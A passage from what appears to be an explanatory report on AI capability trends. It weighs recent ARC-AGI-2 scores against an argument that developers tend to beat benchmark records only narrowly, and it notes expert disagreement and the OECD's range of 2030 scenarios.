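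The ARC-AGI-2 scores only partly fit the argument. GPT-5.5's 85.0% is just 0.4 points above Deep Think's result from two months earlier, much like the batch-normalisation record. But the gains of 15 to 17 points over the previous winter are far more than a developer needed to claim first place. Greenblatt allows for this, since he expects the effect to weaken when it is easy to beat the record by a wide margin. Commercial developers also test a finished model on dozens of benchmarks, so they have less reason than a researcher writing a single paper to stop once they beat any one record.

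Researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are, although methods based on hints and fine-tuning have had some success among models trained with the same recipe. Most experts expect AI to keep improving, but they take a wide range of outcomes seriously. The OECD's four scenarios for 2030 range from stagnation to faster progress than today's.
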